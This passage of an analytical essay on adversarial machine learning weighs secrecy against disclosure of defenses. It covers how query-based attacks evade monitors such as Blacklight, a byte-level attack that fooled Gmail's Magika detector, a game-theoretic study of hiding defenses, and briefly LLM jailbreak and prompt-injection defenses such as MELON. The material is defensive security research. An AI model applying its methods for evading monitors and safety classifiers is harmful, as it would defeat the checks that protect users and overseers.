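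Such attacks usually take thousands of queries, nearly all of them slight variations on one image, so an operator can watch for that pattern. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a monitor that detected the Boundary Attack after fewer than 40 queries on average. Operators can also slow down or cut off a suspicious user, as *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) assumes they will. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, whose first layers are meant to stop attacks that rely on many queries. The filter also delays its verdict, so a spammer gets little useful feedback.

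Attackers have found ways around monitoring as well. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe an earlier attack that used Blacklight's rejections to learn which queries to avoid. Their own attack beat Blacklight without relying on rejections. They consider monitoring necessary but insufficient.

None of this conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle. A query limit restricts attackers even if they know about it, so a tester can include it in the threat model and still assume that the attacker knows the defense. A tester can treat the model's weights as secret in the same way, as long as the attacker is allowed to train substitute models.

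Frequent changes are harder to assess. Rashid and Such (2022) proposed *StratDef*, a malware detector that chooses among several models for each prediction. In most of their tests, the attacker has the training data but does not know which models the detector contains or how it is configured. They report accuracy more than 50% higher in the most adverse conditions. But an attacker who knew the design could build a similar set of models and look for files that fool all of them, as Carlini and Wagner did with MagNet's autoencoders.

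### Gmail's file-type detector

Some of the best field evidence comes from Gmail. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied Magika, a neural network that identifies an attachment's file type so that Gmail can send it to the right malware scanner. Google had released Magika publicly and used the same weights in Gmail, so anyone could compute the model's gradients.

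Nasr and colleagues made Magika misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats by changing 13 bytes that do not affect how a file works. With Google's permission, they sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own second account. They had to remove the ".pdf" extension because Gmail seemed to send files with that extension directly to its PDF scanner.

They then tested what Google could gain by keeping parts of the production system secret:

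- **New weights.** If Google retrained the model and kept the new weights private, an attack that changed 10 bytes succeeded 35% of the time instead of 90%. Attackers who trained many substitutes and fooled them all at once came close to the original rate.
- **Hidden input positions.** Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file. Hiding which ones made attacks harder, but attackers with enough substitutes still succeeded more than 90% of the time. They needed fewer substitutes if they first sent probe files and used the responses to narrow down the positions.
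- **A secret key.** The production model now scrambles those bytes with one round of a standard cipher, a relative of the keyed image defenses. An attacker who trained 512 substitutes with other keys succeeded only about 20% of the time, even after changing 50 bytes.

For the last test, Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the whole method except the key and other random values from training. They say an attacker who has full access to the system or can make many queries could still succeed. As with the keyed image defenses, replacing a leaked key would mean retraining the model.

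### Whether to reveal that a model is defended

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured the value of a much smaller secret, whether a model has any defense. They considered only transfer attacks, arguing that operators can prevent white-box attacks by guarding the weights and can mostly counter black-box attacks by limiting queries. The attacker must choose whether to build the attack on a defended or an undefended substitute model.

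They ran nine attacks on 181 image classifiers, 92 undefended and 89 defended. Eighteen of these served as substitutes and the rest as targets. The defended models came from RobustBench. The perturbation bounds were $8/255$ for CIFAR-10 and $4/255$ for ImageNet. The table shows the average share of images that the targets misclassified.

| Images | Target | No attack | Undefended substitute | Defended substitute |
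|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet | undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet | defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

Attackers did better on average when the substitute matched the target. The advantage was 52 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 26 on ImageNet against undefended targets, but only 5.6 and 2.3 against defended ones. Two of the nine attacks, the weakest overall, did slightly better with an undefended substitute against defended ImageNet models.

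Fenaux and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations of transfer attacks used only undefended substitutes, which made defended models look more robust than they are. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack adds 4.6 points of error with an undefended substitute and 17.2 points with a defended one.

### A game with one hidden choice

To find out what disclosure costs the defender, Fenaux and colleagues treated the choice as a game. The attacker wants the error rate to be as high as possible, and the defender wants it to be as low as possible. These are the error rates on ImageNet for VNI-FGSM, an attack designed to transfer well:

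| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

Suppose the defender chooses a model and reveals the choice before the attacker chooses a substitute. If the target is undefended, the attacker uses an undefended substitute and the error rate is 58.16%. If it is defended, the attacker uses a defended substitute and the error rate is 36.41%. The defender therefore picks the defended model.

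Now suppose they choose at the same time. If the defender always used the defended model, the attacker would always use a defended substitute. But against that substitute the undefended model does better, with 34.84% errors. The defender can exploit this by occasionally using the undefended model, but not so often that the attacker switches to an undefended substitute. Let $q$ be the probability that the defender uses the undefended model. The best $q$ makes both substitutes equally good for the attacker:

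$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q).$$

The solution is $q \approx 0.215$, which gives an error rate of 36.07% with either substitute. Hiding the choice therefore lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

On CIFAR-10, hiding the choice of model gains the defender nothing against the same attack. The defended model has the lower error rate whichever substitute the attacker uses (15.68% versus 85.55% with one, and 29.47% versus 29.82% with the other), so the defender should always use it, and an attacker who knows these figures can work that out.

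Each of the nine attacks gives one such game for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, for a total of 18. Disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of them, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, disclosure did not hurt the defender on CIFAR-10 and hurt it by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

### What the secret is worth

These effects are small. In the ImageNet example, defending the model lowers the error rate by about 22 points when the attacker knows the choice, and hiding the choice lowers it by another third of a point. When Fenaux and colleagues tried this attack with three different defended substitutes, the error rate on defended targets varied by about two points, several times the gain from secrecy.

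The gain in that example also comes mainly from accuracy on unaltered photographs, where undefended models' error rate is about four points lower, and has little to do with robustness. If the game counted only the errors that the attack adds, the defended model would do better against either substitute, and the defender would have no reason to mix.

Fenaux and colleagues present their result as a case where obscurity helps, even though engineers often consider it insufficient on its own. But the harm from disclosure depends on their assumption that a transparent defender must pick one model and announce it. The defender could instead announce that it uses the undefended model 21.5% of the time and keep only each random draw secret. An attacker who knows that percentage still gets 36.07% with either substitute, so publishing the policy does not weaken the defense. Each draw has about 0.75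 bits of Shannon entropy, and Kerckhoffs's principle allows it to be kept secret.

A defender who picks one model and keeps it would have trouble hiding the choice from anyone who can see the model's answers. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images made with VNI-FGSM on an undefended substitute model fool an average undefended model 85.55% of the time and an average defended one 15.68% of the time. An attacker could submit five such images and conclude that the model is undefended if it gets at least three wrong. If errors on different images are independent, this test is right about 97% of the time, whether or not the model is defended. On ImageNet the two rates are closer together, so the attacker would need about 30 images to be right 95% of the time. A defender who picks a new model at random for each image avoids this problem, but then an attacker can resubmit an image until the defender picks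 a model that it fools.

Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a defender with more options to keep secret might gain much more, which is plausible if the defenses fail against different attacks. But they also found that attacks built on one defended model worked against models with different defenses, and that the substitute model's robustness hardly mattered, so hiding which of these defenses is in use would probably add little. We can learn little from their results about detectors, randomized defenses or language models, and the results do not cover attackers who can send queries.

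The game also assumes an attacker who knows the error rates and reasons well. Many attackers may use an undefended substitute, as most published tests have done. Against them, the defended CIFAR-10 models misclassify 15.68% of VNI-FGSM images instead of 29.47%. This benefit of nearly 14 points is much larger than any in the game, but it lasts only until those attackers try a defended substitute.

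### Operating secretly and evaluating openly

Whether an operator should hide a deployed defense is a separate question from whether to count that secrecy when measuring the defense's robustness. People who defend secrecy often answer only the first question but seem to have answered both.

Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability $a$ when the attacker knows about the defense and with a lower probability $b$ when the attacker does not. If a share $\pi$ of attackers know, the overall success rate is

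$$\pi a + (1-\pi)\,b.$$

Hiding the defense keeps $\pi$ low, which is a good reason to do it if it has no drawbacks. A tester can estimate $a$ and $b$, but nobody can measure $\pi$ reliably, and one leak could raise it to nearly 1 overnight. Someone who reports only $b$ is assuming that this will not happen. The argument of Apruzzese and colleagues may describe most of today's attackers. That is a good reason to report $b$ as well as $a$, but not to replace $a$ with $b$.

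Secrecy can also keep researchers from finding and fixing flaws. Carlini could find the bug in Sabre's evaluation because the code was public. Releasing Magika gave attackers its weights, but it also let researchers find the weakness and help fix it.

Google's handling of Magika after the attack separates what to keep secret in deployment from what to assume attackers know in testing. Google runs private weights and a secret key in Gmail, while Nasr and colleagues published the method and the defense's code and tested the defense against attackers who know the method. They withheld their attack code and the training data. Magika's developers had given them 1,130 test files, ten for each file type, and Gmail's engineers worked with them on the attack and the defense.

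Language-model developers also disclose some of their defenses. Fenaux and colleagues name Anthropic and OpenAI as champions of this kind of transparency. They cite Anthropic's 2025 posts on its browser-agent pilot and on Constitutional Classifiers, a defense against jailbreaks, as well as an OpenAI post on using more computation per answer to improve robustness. Announcing a defense reveals that it exists, which is the one fact the defender hides in their game. This probably helps attackers little, since users whose prompts the system blocks can already tell that it has some defense.

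Apruzzese and colleagues write that machine-learning systems openly available for security research are hard to find. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning they reviewed from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only half had public source code. They recommend that companies offer bug bounties and release schematics of their systems. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, note that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are parts of larger systems.

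An operator that wants to keep a defense confidential can still explain it to the testers it hires and withhold only the keys it could replace. If the testers know nothing about the defense, their attacks may fail because the defense is strong or because they don't know how it works, and the operator cannot tell how much protection a leak would remove. Testing with and without this knowledge lets the operator measure the difference. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95% of the time with it.
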